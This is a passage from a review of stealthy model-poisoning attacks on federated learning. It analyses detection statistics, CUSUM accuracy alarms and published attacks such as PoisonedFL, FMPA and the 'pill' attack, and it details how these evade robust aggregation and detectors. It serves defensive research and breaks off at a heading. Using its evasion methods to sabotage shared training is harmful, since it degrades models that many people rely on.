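*PoiCGAN* (2026) also uses an inverse distance, with a larger value meaning better concealment. The value approaches infinity as the two groups' centres meet, even if one group is tightly packed and the other is spread out. The compression to two numbers may also have removed other differences between the groups.

The VagueGAN experiments themselves show how misleading this can be. With four malicious clients among 20, a test that looked for outliers after the compression found on average only 0.6 of the four. The same study's own defence also measured how much each client's models varied over 80 rounds. In one published run, the four malicious clients had spreads of 0.92 to 1.35, while the honest clients ranged from 3.29 to 8.33 and the baseline was 5.55. Because the malicious clients kept training on similar generated images, their models were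 too consistent. The defence scores the absolute difference from the baseline, so an unusually small spread counts as suspicious, and it found 3.9 of the four on average. (Some published scores for honest clients with wide spreads are lower than the stated formula gives, but the malicious clients score highest either way.)

Other defences look for updates that are too similar to each other. *Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2026) considers a server that discards an update if it is too far from the global update or if its cosine similarity to the other updates is too high. *FedGraph* (2026), a defence against backdoors in language models, uses the fact that malicious clients with a common goal tend to send very similar updates, while honest clients with different text do not. An attack can look normal when the server compares each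 update with the average but be detected when the server compares pairs of updates.

The stage of training matters too. *Secure-CHG* (2026) points out that once a model has nearly converged, the average update shrinks towards zero and is mostly noise. About half of the honest updates then point away from it, so a negative cosine similarity is no longer suspicious. The paper also claims that honest and malicious similarities overlap perfectly if the attacker imitates zero-mean noise, but such an update would do no lasting damage. A slow attack needs a bias in a consistent direction, which makes the overlap imperfect, although it may still be close enough to defeat a test based on a single round.

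### Detection rates

Researchers often sum up a detection test with two rates. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that the server flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates it flags. Neither means much alone, since a server that flags every update has a true positive rate of 100%.

Even together, the true and false positive rates can mislead when malicious clients are rare. Suppose a server receives 1,000 updates, ten of them malicious, and its test has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The test flags nine malicious updates and about 50 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, is only about 15%.

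It also matters whether the rates refer to updates or to clients. A system might reject many honest updates in every round but permanently exclude few clients, or reject almost no updates and still exclude a client after many small penalties. *PoCQ* (2026), a defence for networks without a central server, reports the two separately, counting the updates the network excluded in each round and the clients it blacklisted at any point in 50 rounds.

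For a slow attack the difference can be very large. If a server catches a malicious client in only 5% of rounds, the attack evades detection 95% of the time and a paper might reasonably call it stealthy. But over 50 independent rounds, the chance that the server flags the client at least once is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$$

The server can't simply exclude every client it flags once. With a false positive rate of 1% per round, that rule would exclude about 39% of honest clients over 50 rounds if the flags were independent. With non-IID data they would not be, because the server would tend to flag the same unusual honest clients repeatedly.

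Detection rates also depend steeply on the size of the attack. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulated ten clients over 500 rounds and shifted the parameters of five of them at the midpoint. With no shift, the test raised a false alarm in 4.6% of runs. It detected a shift of 0.5 in 17.2% of runs, a shift of 1 in 96.6%, and shifts of 1.5 or more in every run. The same attack could therefore appear nearly undetectable or easy to catch, depending on which shift sizes a paper tests.

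The test was also slow to detect attacks. When it detected a shift of 1, it did so around round 412 on average, about 160 rounds after the attack began. Even for a shift of 3, the delay was about 85 rounds. A test with a detection rate of nearly 100% may therefore detect attacks too late to prevent much of the damage, so papers need to report how much accuracy the model had lost by the time of detection.

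Damage and stealth should come from the same run, because an attacker can usually trade one for the other. In the VagueGAN experiments, a setting that made the generated images noisier lowered accuracy further but moved the poisoned models away from the honest ones. A paper that took its damage result from an aggressive setting and its stealth result from a cautious one would report a combination that was not measured in any single run.

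### Limits on accuracy loss

None of these rates measures outcome stealth. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, report that accuracy "drops gradually" under their attack and that existing defences fail to detect it. That failure does not show whether an operator watching the accuracy curve would have missed the drop.

The VagueGAN study also judges stealth by how much the global model's accuracy fluctuates from round to round, and finds that VagueGAN causes smaller swings than the other attacks. Large swings would attract attention, but a model that loses exactly 0.1 points in every round hardly fluctuates. A steady decline would therefore count as very stealthy by this measure, however far it went.

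Kaur, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *STAIN-FL*, studied a backdoor in a system that four agencies train to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One malicious agency teaches the model to treat incidents in poorly lit scenes as normal. Kaur and colleagues call the attack stealthy if average accuracy on clean videos during the attack is less than 5% below its average over the previous five rounds. They chose 5% because accuracy already fluctuated by 2–3% in either direction without an attack.

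| Attack pattern | Mean accuracy drop, federated averaging | Mean accuracy drop, FedProx |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse (some rounds) | 1.66% | 1.03% |
| Continuous (every round) | 7.51% | 4.23% |

The sparse attack stayed under the limit in every configuration. The continuous attack exceeded it in every configuration under federated averaging and in some under FedProx, a variant that discourages clients from moving far from the global model. At least by this standard, the spacing of the poisoned rounds made a large difference.

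The standard is fairly easy for an attacker to meet. Kaur and colleagues ran no detector, so the 5% limit is an assumption about what an operator would notice. The fluctuation of 2–3% applies to single rounds, while the reported drop is an average over an attack of about 30 rounds, and averages are less noisy. If the fluctuation is a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the rounds are independent, the difference between a five-round baseline and a 30-round attack has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 1.2 points, so a drop of 1.66 could easily be chance. With 30 baseline rounds, the standard error would be about 0.65, and the same drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

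An average can also hide a trend. If accuracy fell steadily from 0 to 9% below the baseline during the attack, the mean drop would be about 4.5% and the attack would pass the stealth test. The attack also began in round 50 of 1,000, when the model may still have been improving. If it was, a comparison with earlier rounds understates the loss.

These results also come from a backdoor. For an untargeted attacker, a mean loss of 1.66% would be a modest success at best.

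### Watching accuracy over many rounds

What an operator could notice depends on the alarm rule. Suppose the global model has an accuracy of 90% and the server tests it on 1,000 examples. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or 0.95 percentage points. The operator therefore ignores small changes and raises an alarm only if accuracy drops by 3 points from one round to the next. As in the earlier example, an attack that lowers accuracy by 0.1 points per round never triggers such a rule, noise aside, and after 50 rounds it has cost 5 points.

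A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls instead of judging each one separately. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control, and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) suggests it for monitoring a federated system's parameters or data. Applied to accuracy, it works like this:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + (A_0 - A_t) - k\right)$$

Here $A_0$ is a fixed baseline, in this case 90%, and $S_0 = 0$. The allowance $k$ is the shortfall the operator tolerates each round, and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. This example uses $k = 0.5$ points, about half the standard error, and $h = 4.75$ points, five times the standard error.

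For the first five rounds the shortfall is no more than 0.5, so the sum stays at zero. Round 6 adds 0.1, round 7 adds 0.2, and so on. The sum is 1.5 after round 10 and 4.5 after round 14. In round 15 it reaches 5.5 and the alarm goes off, by which time the model has lost only 1.5 points.

Much of this is due to the fixed baseline. Operators may prefer a baseline that moves with recent accuracy, since accuracy also changes for ordinary reasons, but a slow attack then lowers the baseline too, which security researchers call frog-boiling. If the baseline is the average of the previous five rounds, it lies on average three rounds in the past. The shortfall is then never more than 0.3 points, which is below the allowance, so the sum never rises above zero. With a ten-round average, the shortfall settles at 0.55 points, which exceeds the allowance by 0.05 per round, and the alarm does not go off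 until round 103.

| Alarm rule | Round of alarm, ignoring noise | Accuracy lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3-point drop from the previous round | Never | No limit |
| 3 points below a fixed baseline | 30 | 3.0 points |
| CUSUM, fixed baseline | 15 | 1.5 points |
| CUSUM, average of previous 10 rounds | 103 | 10.3 points |
| CUSUM, average of previous 5 rounds | Never | No limit |

A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. It is useful only after accuracy has levelled off, because an attack that merely slows the model's improvement produces no shortfall to add up. After a harmless but lasting change in the data, it would keep setting off the alarm until someone reset it. Resetting it too readily, however, turns it into a moving baseline.

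### Noise and repeated use of one test set

The table ignores noise, which affects the rules differently. Suppose the server tests each round's model on 1,000 new examples. Noise in both measurements then gives the difference between two successive rounds a standard error of 1.34 points. A 3-point drop occurs in about one round in 80 by chance alone and in about one in 65 with the attack, so the round-to-round rule goes off nearly as often without an attack as with one.

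The CUSUM does much better because independent errors tend to cancel in the sum, while the decline accumulates. With an exact baseline, it would raise a false alarm roughly once in 1,200 rounds. The rule that waits for a 3-point gap below a fixed baseline has a similar false alarm rate but, without noise, takes twice as long to detect the decline. With noise, either alarm may come several rounds earlier or later than in the table.

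The decline is also easier to detect over more rounds when a straight line is fitted to the accuracy curve. Over ten rounds, the standard error of the slope is about 0.10 points per round, as large as the decline itself. Over 50 rounds, it is about 0.009, small enough for the decline to be clear.

However, the baseline must be accurate. If the operator measures it once, on 1,000 examples that happen to make it 0.95 points too high, every later round appears to fall short of it by 0.95 points on average. The CUSUM then grows by about 0.45 per round and raises a false alarm after about 11 rounds. Averaging the baseline over 30 rounds of new examples would reduce its typical error to about 0.17 points, well below the allowance.

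Most experiments reuse one test set in every round. If the examples are slightly too easy, they are too easy for the baseline and for every later round, so the error largely cancels in the difference. The standard error of the difference then depends on how many answers change. Suppose that between two rounds, on a test set of 1,000 examples, the model gets 15 wrong that it used to get right, and 5 right that it used to get wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 1 point, and the standard error of this change is about $\sqrt{15 + 5}/1000$, or 0.45 points, compared with 1.34 for two separate test sets.

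The sketch experiments show how large this advantage can be. With 5,000 images and an accuracy near 97.6%, the ordinary standard error is 0.22 points. Yet in the clean run of Perifanis and Pavlidis, accuracy stayed within a range of 0.14 points over 50 rounds. The backdoored models ended at 97.34% and 97.10%, which is 13 and 25 images below the worst clean round. An operator who had recorded the starting accuracy of 97.66% on the same images could have seen a small fall, but would have needed a clean run to know that it was unusual.

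Reusing the same test examples also creates problems. The global model carries over from round to round, so a harmless dip in accuracy on those examples can last for many rounds, and the CUSUM will add it up as if it were an attack. The operator therefore has to set the allowance and the alarm limit from past rounds of the same system, and assume that nobody was poisoning it then. The test set can also be unrepresentative. In the sketch experiments, the starting model had already trained on nearly 80% of the test images. Perifanis and Pavlidis note that comparisons between their runs remain valid, but that an attacker may find it harder to change the model's predictions on images it has already seen, in which case the test would understate the damage to new ones.

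### What a paper should report

To let readers judge a claim of stealth, a paper should report:

- accuracy in every round, with and without the attack, over several runs that use the same data and aggregation rule
- the size of the test set, whether each round reuses it, and how much accuracy varies without an attack
- what the server compares, whether it also flags updates that are too close, and the true and false positive rates per update and per client
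- the damage and the detection rates from the same runs
- for outcome stealth, an alarm rule that the researchers actually ran, with its baseline, its false alarm rate and the accuracy lost before it went off.

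## Experiments with small, persistent changes to updates

Four studies have tested attacks that depend on malicious clients sending modest changes round after round. In all four, the attacks lowered accuracy despite defences that inspect updates. However, none reported accuracy slowly declining from an established level or tested whether an operator watching the accuracy curve would have noticed.

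### "A Little Is Enough"

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) showed in *A Little Is Enough* that an attacker can do much damage with updates close to the honest ones. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that such updates had to be far from the honest ones. The paper studied distributed training in which each client, or "worker", holds a random share of one dataset. The data are therefore IID, which should favour the defences.

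For each parameter, the corrupt workers take the average honest value and add a fixed multiple of the standard deviation among honest workers. The multiple must be small enough that some honest workers still have higher values. In the paper's example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupt. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers with values above the corrupt one. Two out of 50 is 4%, and in a normal distribution 4% of values are more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. Baruch and colleagues conclude that a shift of 1.75 standard deviations will usually make the corrupt value the median, which the server then adopts.

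The limit of 1.75 is slightly too high, since only the 26 honest workers can supply the two extreme values, and on average only one of their values lies beyond 1.75. Applying the same reasoning to 26 workers gives a limit of about 1.43. The conclusion still holds, because with 24 of 50 values near the top, the median falls among the highest honest values.

The attacker doesn't need to see any honest updates. With IID data, the corrupt workers can estimate the average and spread of the honest updates from the ones they would have sent if honest. Later papers often give the attacker more information. *PoCQ*, which still used the attack as a test in 2026, lets the attacker see every honest update in the round and calls this "a deliberate concession", because a real attacker on its network couldn't see them.

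### Why the robust rules did worse than averaging

Baruch and colleagues first tested how large a shift does damage by shifting every worker's updates, with no defence in place. A shift of one standard deviation lowered the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 20.9%, but on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, only from 96.1% to 82.4%. They attribute the difference to the difficulty of the task. Workers' updates vary more on CIFAR-10, they argue, so one standard deviation is a larger change.

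They then trained on CIFAR-10 with 51 workers, about 20% of them corrupt, and again used a shift of one standard deviation. The reported losses must be percentages of the original accuracy, since Krum's 66% loss is larger than the original accuracy of 59.6%. The last column converts them to absolute figures.

| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 43% |
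| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates, then takes their trimmed mean. The paper's headline result is that 20% of workers can cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by 50%. This loss is also relative, and it roughly matches the figure for Bulyan.

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the attack. If a fifth of the workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by 0.2 standard deviations. The trimmed mean in this experiment keeps the values nearest the median. The attack pulls the median to one side, so the trimmed mean keeps the corrupt values and discards many honest ones on the other side. If the noise is normally distributed, this moves the result by about 0.5 standard deviations.

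Krum performs even worse because it selects an update that is close to others, and the corrupt workers all send identical ones. Once Krum picks that update, the model moves by the full standard deviation, as if every worker were corrupt. Krum's accuracy of about 20% is close to the 20.9% measured when every worker's update was shifted.

Baruch and colleagues point out that all of these defences assessed each round separately. They therefore could not detect that the same workers kept biasing their updates in the same direction. Karimireddy and colleagues base their lower bound on this weakness.

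A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether its result was a tautology, because it shows defences failing outside their own assumptions. The published abstract does limit the attack to cases where the variance between workers' gradients is high enough. The objection is fair as a defence of the proofs behind these methods, which do not cover so much noise. But the noise in these experiments came from ordinary training on a standard dataset, so an operator could not rely on those proofs in practice.

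### Would the server have noticed?

The attack by Baruch and colleagues was meant to prevent the model from converging, so accuracy fails to reach its normal level instead of falling from it. They don't claim that this loss of accuracy would go unnoticed. In their setup, the server tests the model after every round, and they write that the server "is aware of the attack". They expect a real operator to respond by blocking groups of workers and checking whether accuracy improves.

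They are more optimistic about a backdoor version, which lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 59.6% to as low as 51.9%. They call this drop "probably unsuspicious" to a server that is training for a new task and doesn't know what accuracy to expect. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

These updates may also be easier to detect than these results suggest. A 2026 comparison, covered in the next section, found that updates of this kind can stand out because they are too close to the average.

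### Why some attacks cancel out

Small shifts made in every round add up only if they keep pointing in the same direction. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured the share of parameters that an attack pushed in opposite directions in consecutive rounds.

One attack they examined, by Minghong Fang and colleagues, tries to push the model away from where honest training would take it. They tested it on MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation. For roughly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the directions reversed each round, and the model made many errors. In about the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% reversed, and the model ended up accurate. Accuracy therefore started low and recovered later, rather than declining slowly.

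This makes sense for any attack that takes its direction from the honest updates, which are mostly noise once a model has nearly converged.

Suppose an attack moves one parameter by 0.01 in each of 1,000 rounds, the direction reverses at random, and honest training doesn't correct the change.

| Chance of reversing in each round | Typical distance moved after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 0.95 |
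| 40% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.32 |

Even a 10% chance of reversal removes more than nine-tenths of the effect. When there are no reversals, the distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but random reversals reduce this to growth with the square root of that number.

Xie and colleagues designed an attack, PoisonedFL, that picks a random direction at the start and keeps to it. In every round, all the malicious clients push the global model in that direction, adjusting the size of their updates according to how the model has responded. A random direction is enough because moving a trained network's parameters far enough in any such direction reduces its accuracy to nearly that of guessing. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to honest clients' updates or any knowledge of the defence.

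The clearest evidence that direction matters comes from tests of norm bounding, a defence that shortens every long update to a set length. In one test, malicious clients sent enormous random updates. After shortening, these had no effect on the error rate on CIFAR-10, which was 34.7%, compared with 35.0% without an attack. When PoisonedFL also sent enormous updates but kept its direction, the error rate was about as high as the 90% reached by the normal version. The defence limited the length of the updates in both cases, but PoisonedFL's clients also all send the same update within a round, and this agreement may explain part of the difference.

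### What PoisonedFL did to accuracy

Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. The fake clients were 17% of the total, although the paper describes them as 20%. The server picked a tenth of the clients in each round, and training ran for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters) and Purchase (shopping records). The table gives the error rate on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 90%.

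| Defence | How it works | No attack | "A Little Is Enough" | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain average | 34.2% | 34.9% | 90.0% |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates that Krum selects | 34.8% | 34.6% | 90.0% |
| Median | Takes the middle value of each parameter | 34.5% | 34.3% | 90.0% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops extreme values | 34.7% | 35.2% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | Shortens long updates | 35.0% | 36.0% | 90.0% |
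| FLTrust | Compares updates with the server's own | 34.8% | 34.2% | 88.8% |
| FLAME | Groups clients by direction and removes suspicious groups | 37.5% | 35.4% | 80.1% |
| FLCert | Trains ten models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote | 37.9% | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| FLDetector | Removes clients that behave inconsistently over time | 34.5% | 37.8% | 90.0% |

Across all five datasets, PoisonedFL raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. The smallest increase was on Purchase with FLAME, from 12% to 28%. With 60 fake clients instead of 240, the attack still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME. It also worked when honest clients had IID data, whereas the older attacks became weaker because honest updates varied less, making malicious ones easier to distinguish.

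FLDetector is the only defence in the table that uses clients' behaviour over several rounds. It flags inconsistent clients, and PoisonedFL's clients are very consistent, so it flagged none of them. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) concludes from PoisonedFL that defences need a memory of earlier rounds. FLDetector's failure suggests that memory helps only if the server looks for the right pattern.

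### Conflicting results for the older attack

The most surprising result in the table is that the "A Little Is Enough" attack had almost no effect. This attack, by Baruch and colleagues, adds a positive amount to every parameter in every round, so its shift already has a constant direction. Xie and colleagues attribute the weakness of older attacks to cancellation, but they measured reversals for only two of them, and this wasn't one.

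The size of the shift may be a better explanation. Xie and colleagues used a shift of 0.74 standard deviations. With 17% of clients malicious, this moves a plain average by about 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.2 in the original CIFAR-10 experiment. The models, training settings and numbers of clients also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't isolate the cause.

In *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran the "A Little Is Enough" attack on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients. With median aggregation, the model lost 38% of its accuracy in relative terms. Xie and colleagues found no loss from the same attack on the same dataset and aggregation rule.

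The two groups also disagree about the effect of selecting clients at random. Zhang and colleagues found that it weakened every attack they tried, because the attacker could no longer affect every round. Xie and colleagues varied the share of clients per round from 1% to 100% on Fashion-MNIST and saw almost no effect. A claim about whether such an attack defeats the median therefore means little without the details of the training run.

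### Persistence without perfect stealth

Defenses could partly distinguish PoisonedFL's updates from honest ones. On the Purchase dataset, only 32% of the malicious updates got past Multi-Krum and 44% got past FLAME. Multi-Krum kept as many updates as there were honest clients, so a random choice would have let through about 83% of the malicious ones. The attack still succeeded because the malicious updates that got through all pushed the model in the same direction.

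FLTrust did worse as a filter. It gave malicious updates an average weight of 0.008 and honest ones 0.007.

Unlike in the drift example, the model's accuracy fell to the level of random guessing before the honest clients' updates could balance the attack. The final result is not stealthy, and Xie and colleagues don't claim it is. They expect the operator to abandon the ruined model, which they count as success for an attacker who wants to deny people the service.

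Xie and colleagues report PoisonedFL's error rates only for the end of training, so it is unclear whether accuracy fell gradually. Spread evenly over 10,000 rounds, the loss on CIFAR-10 would be less than 0.006 percentage points per round, far too little to trigger an alarm that compares successive rounds. But accuracy could just as well have collapsed within a few hundred rounds. Xie and colleagues did not test an accuracy alarm.

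### Defences designed against PoisonedFL

Xie and colleagues also built two detectors for a server that knows how the attack works. One counts how often the parameters in a client's updates change direction between rounds, since those in PoisonedFL's updates never do. The other measures how closely a client's updates match those of other clients, since PoisonedFL's clients all send the same update. With either detector, the server sorts clients into two groups and removes the suspicious group, unless the groups overlap so much that the difference could be chance. It then retrains the model without the removed clients.

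Both detectors identified the fake clients accurately when the attack stayed the same, so Xie and colleagues modified it. To evade the direction test, the fake clients reversed a small, random share of their changes and made the reversed ones tiny. To evade the similarity test, they added noise to the sizes of their changes. With enough reversals or enough noise, detection failed and the model's accuracy still fell to the level of random guessing.

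This shows that each detector can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Xie and colleagues tested the detectors separately, so we don't know what would happen if the server ran both at once. They also gave the similarity test the number of fake clients, an advantage a real server would lack.

A third defence shrinks the total change to the model since the start of training, without changing anything about the clients. With this defence, the error rate fell but remained high. Shrinking the change does not alter its direction, and much of that direction came from the attacker.

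### Aiming for a chosen loss

An attacker who wants to avoid notice has reason to keep the model's accuracy well above chance. One version of FMPA, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, aims for a particular loss of accuracy. They imagine a company that wants a competitor's model to be slightly worse than its own "without getting noticed".

The malicious clients use past global models to predict what the next one would be without an attack. They then train a slightly less accurate version of it and send updates meant to turn the global model into that version. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients and target accuracy losses of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The table shows how far the actual accuracy loss was from the target for each of nine aggregation rules.

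| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Miss at 2.5% | Miss at 5% | Miss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 84.70% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Norm bounding | 84.48% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Multi-Krum | 84.53% | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Median | 80.62% | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| Bulyan | 83.78% | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
| Trimmed mean | 84.20% | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Centred clipping | 83.88% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
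| AFA | 82.57% | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| DnC | 84.15% | 0.58 | 1.21 | 3.29 |

In 22 of the 27 cases, the accuracy loss was less than 1 percentage point from the attacker's target. Control was best under plain averaging, where the attacker can most easily work out how its updates will affect the result. It was worst under DnC, where the loss differed from a 10% target by about 3.3 points. The paper gives only the size of the miss, so it is unclear whether DnC limited the loss to about 6.7% or increased it to about 13.3%.

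These are the most relevant results so far for outcome stealth, because a loss of 2.5% could easily be mistaken for an ordinary result. Even without an attack, the median was 4.1 points less accurate than plain averaging.

However, Zhang and colleagues only infer that the attack would go unnoticed and did not test this. They argue that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to recognise because the server has no access to the clients' data or to the accuracy the model should reach. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the same problem, the lack of an attack-free run for comparison. It applies to a new model that levels off slightly too low, but much less to a model with a known record, where a lasting drop of 2.5 points would be easy to measure. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the standard error at this accuracy is only about 0.36 points.

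The experiments measured how close the final loss came to the target, so they don't show whether accuracy declined slowly or just stayed below its normal level. An attacker could in principle produce a slow decline by lowering the target a little at a time, but Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this.

Controlling the outcome may also make the updates easier to detect. The version of FMPA that aims for maximum damage keeps its updates within the normal distance from an estimated honest average, but the controlled version omits this step. If attackers control a fifth of the clients, each must send a change about five times as large as the shift they want in a plain average. FMPA came close to its targets under robust rules, which suggests that enough of these changes got through, but Zhang and colleagues report no detection rates for them.

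### Poisoning a small part of the network

The attacks described so far alter parameters throughout the model. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) concentrate the change in a narrow path through the network, which they call a pill. The path is one neuron or channel wide in most layers. An existing attack poisons the pill, while the rest of the update imitates honest training. The malicious clients then adjust the whole update so that its distance and direction resemble those of honest updates, and gradually cut the pill's connections to the rest of the network.

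Guo and colleagues added the pill to four older attacks. The table gives error rates for one of them, the "Trim attack", on Fashion-MNIST with 50 clients and IID data. Fang and colleagues designed this attack to target the trimmed mean.

| Defence | No attack | Trim attack, 20% malicious | With pill, 20% malicious | With pill, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 10.9% | 24.3% | 61.8% | 50.8% |
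| FLTrust | 10.7% | 10.9% | 57.6% | 13.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 10.5% | 13.9% | 63.8% | 33.4% |
| Bulyan | 10.5% | 14.6% | 28.4% | 12.6% |
| Median | 12.3% | 17.4% | 45.3% | 28.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 10.6% | 17.9% | 21.9% | 12.7% |
| FLDetector | 11.5% | 11.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% |

When 20% of clients were malicious, the pill raised the error rate in 23 of 28 cases across all four attacks, by 27 points on average. These figures somewhat favour the attack, because Guo and colleagues tried six ways of choosing and changing the pill during training and reported the most effective one for each result. A real attacker would have to choose a method before seeing the results.

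The damage also persisted in some runs as malicious clients left. In one test, their share fell in steps from 20% to 5% during training. The Trim attack with the pill still produced a final error rate of 28.5% under Multi-Krum, compared with 10.5% without an attack. Under the trimmed mean, the error rate was 10.9%, about the same as normal.

### How the pill affected detection

Guo and colleagues used the scores from Multi-Krum and FLTrust to measure how stealthy the malicious updates were. Without the pill, malicious clients' Multi-Krum scores were often clearly higher or lower than those of honest clients, but with it they closely matched the honest scores throughout training. Under FLTrust, malicious updates without the pill often pointed away from the server's own update and so received no weight. With the pill, they pointed in much the same direction as honest updates or were closer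 to the server's.

These are average scores, and Guo and colleagues don't convert them into true and false positive rates. A two-sided test might also flag an update that matches the server's more closely than honest updates do.

Guo and colleagues designed one defence, DSTrust, with the pill in mind. It weights each update by its direction and its distance from the server's own update. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that DSTrust fails. With IID data and 20% malicious clients, the error rate without an attack was 10.8%. The pill raised it to 62.9% with the Trim attack, but only to 12.9–16.7% with the other three attacks. With non-IID data, two of the four attacks left the error rate within 2 percentage points of normal. Most of the average increase they report comes from the Trim attack.

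A defence that mostly works could make an attack harder to notice from its effect on accuracy. An error rate of 63% is obvious, but 13% instead of 11% might look like an ordinary difference between training runs. Several results with 10% malicious clients might also look like ordinary variation.

The poisoning builds up over the rounds, but this did not produce a slow fall in accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that the model deteriorated earlier with the pill than without it. They did not test whether an operator would notice.

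Another possible warning sign appeared in the honest clients' updates, which moved further and further apart as training went on under the pill attack. Under the original attacks, their spread stayed steady. The growing spread may help malicious updates blend in, but a server that recorded it each round could detect the increase without knowing which clients were malicious. The server would need access to individual updates and would have to rule out ordinary causes, such as a change in the clients' data.

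## Experiments with updates modelled on those of honest clients

Another way to hide a malicious update is to learn which features honest updates share and build one that has them too. Li and colleagues did this in *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, quoted earlier for its claim that accuracy "drops gradually" while defences fail to detect the attack. Four later papers, all co-written by Kai Li, extend the method, most recently to language models. The malicious updates in these experiments have come to look more like honest ones, but there is much less evidence that an operator would miss the loss of accuracy.

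### The graph-autoencoder attack

The attacker is a registered client with no training data. It picks up the models that nearby devices send to the server by radio, and it receives the global model as every client does.

The attacker builds a graph in which each point is one client's model and the strength of each link is the cosine similarity between the two models it connects. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, produces an altered version of the graph. The attacker combines this version with features of the honest models to create a malicious model.

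Its goal is to make the global model's loss as large as possible while staying close to the global model:

$$\max_{w^a} F(w_g^a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w^a - w_g^a \rVert \leq d_T$$

Here $w^a$ is the malicious model, $w_g^a$ is the global model that results from including it, $F$ is the training loss and $d_T$ is the distance limit.

The limit also restricts how far the attacker can move the global model in one round. A malicious model with weight $\alpha$ in the average moves the result by $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its own distance from the global model, so one malicious client among five with equal weights can move the global model by at most $d_T/4$ per round. As in the drift example, small movements can add up if they are in the same direction. However, the attacker solves the problem again in every round, and the formula does not require a constant direction.

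### What happened to accuracy

Li and colleagues tested the attack on support vector machines, simple classifiers that separate classes with a flat boundary. In the main experiment, five devices trained for 100 rounds on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment with 15 devices.

| Dataset | Individual devices under attack | Global model under attack | Drop in average accuracy, 15 devices |
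|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two fell, from 75% to 55% and from 92% to 59% | About 82% | About 20% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Two fell, by 37% and 24%; two others changed little or rose slightly | About 81% | About 37% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four were below 50% | About 25% | About 12% |

The declines on MNIST are in the accuracy of individual devices' models. The global model, which the server would monitor, fluctuated around a lower accuracy than normal, which Li and colleagues describe as hindered convergence. So even in the study that makes the claim most directly, the global model seems to have levelled off at a lower accuracy rather than gradually losing accuracy it had already reached.

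One of the two MNIST declines, device 1's fall from 75% to 55%, may have occurred in the attacker's own model rather than an honest client's. According to the text, the accuracy plots cover five honest devices, but the plots of distances, which also have five devices, label device 1 as the attacker. The discussion of CIFAR-10 refers to "all four user devices", which would fit four honest devices and one malicious one.

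Li and colleagues report that accuracy without an attack quickly reaches 96%, but they don't say on which dataset. Their plot of the global model's accuracy has three curves under attack, one per dataset, but only one attack-free curve. Comparing the 96% with the 25% on CIFAR-10 would suggest that the attack lowered accuracy by 71 points, but CIFAR-10 is much harder than MNIST, so accuracy on it would be lower even without an attack.

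The experiment with 15 devices is a better guide because it has an attack-free curve for each dataset. Accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 in that experiment was about 12%, the smallest among the three datasets.

It is also unclear how many classes the models had to distinguish. The datasets have ten, but the printed loss function is for two, as is the paper's illustration, which sorts 30 images into pairs such as "0" and "6". The 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes more sense with ten classes, because guessing would give 10% with ten and 50% with two.

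Some of the other results are as expected from a real attack. With two attackers, accuracy improved as the number of devices rose from 5 to 25, because the honest clients diluted the malicious models. Overhearing more devices made the attack stronger. As the number of overheard devices rose from 3 to 25, average accuracy fell by 13.6% on MNIST, 11.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 16.4% on CIFAR-10.

### Closer than the honest clients

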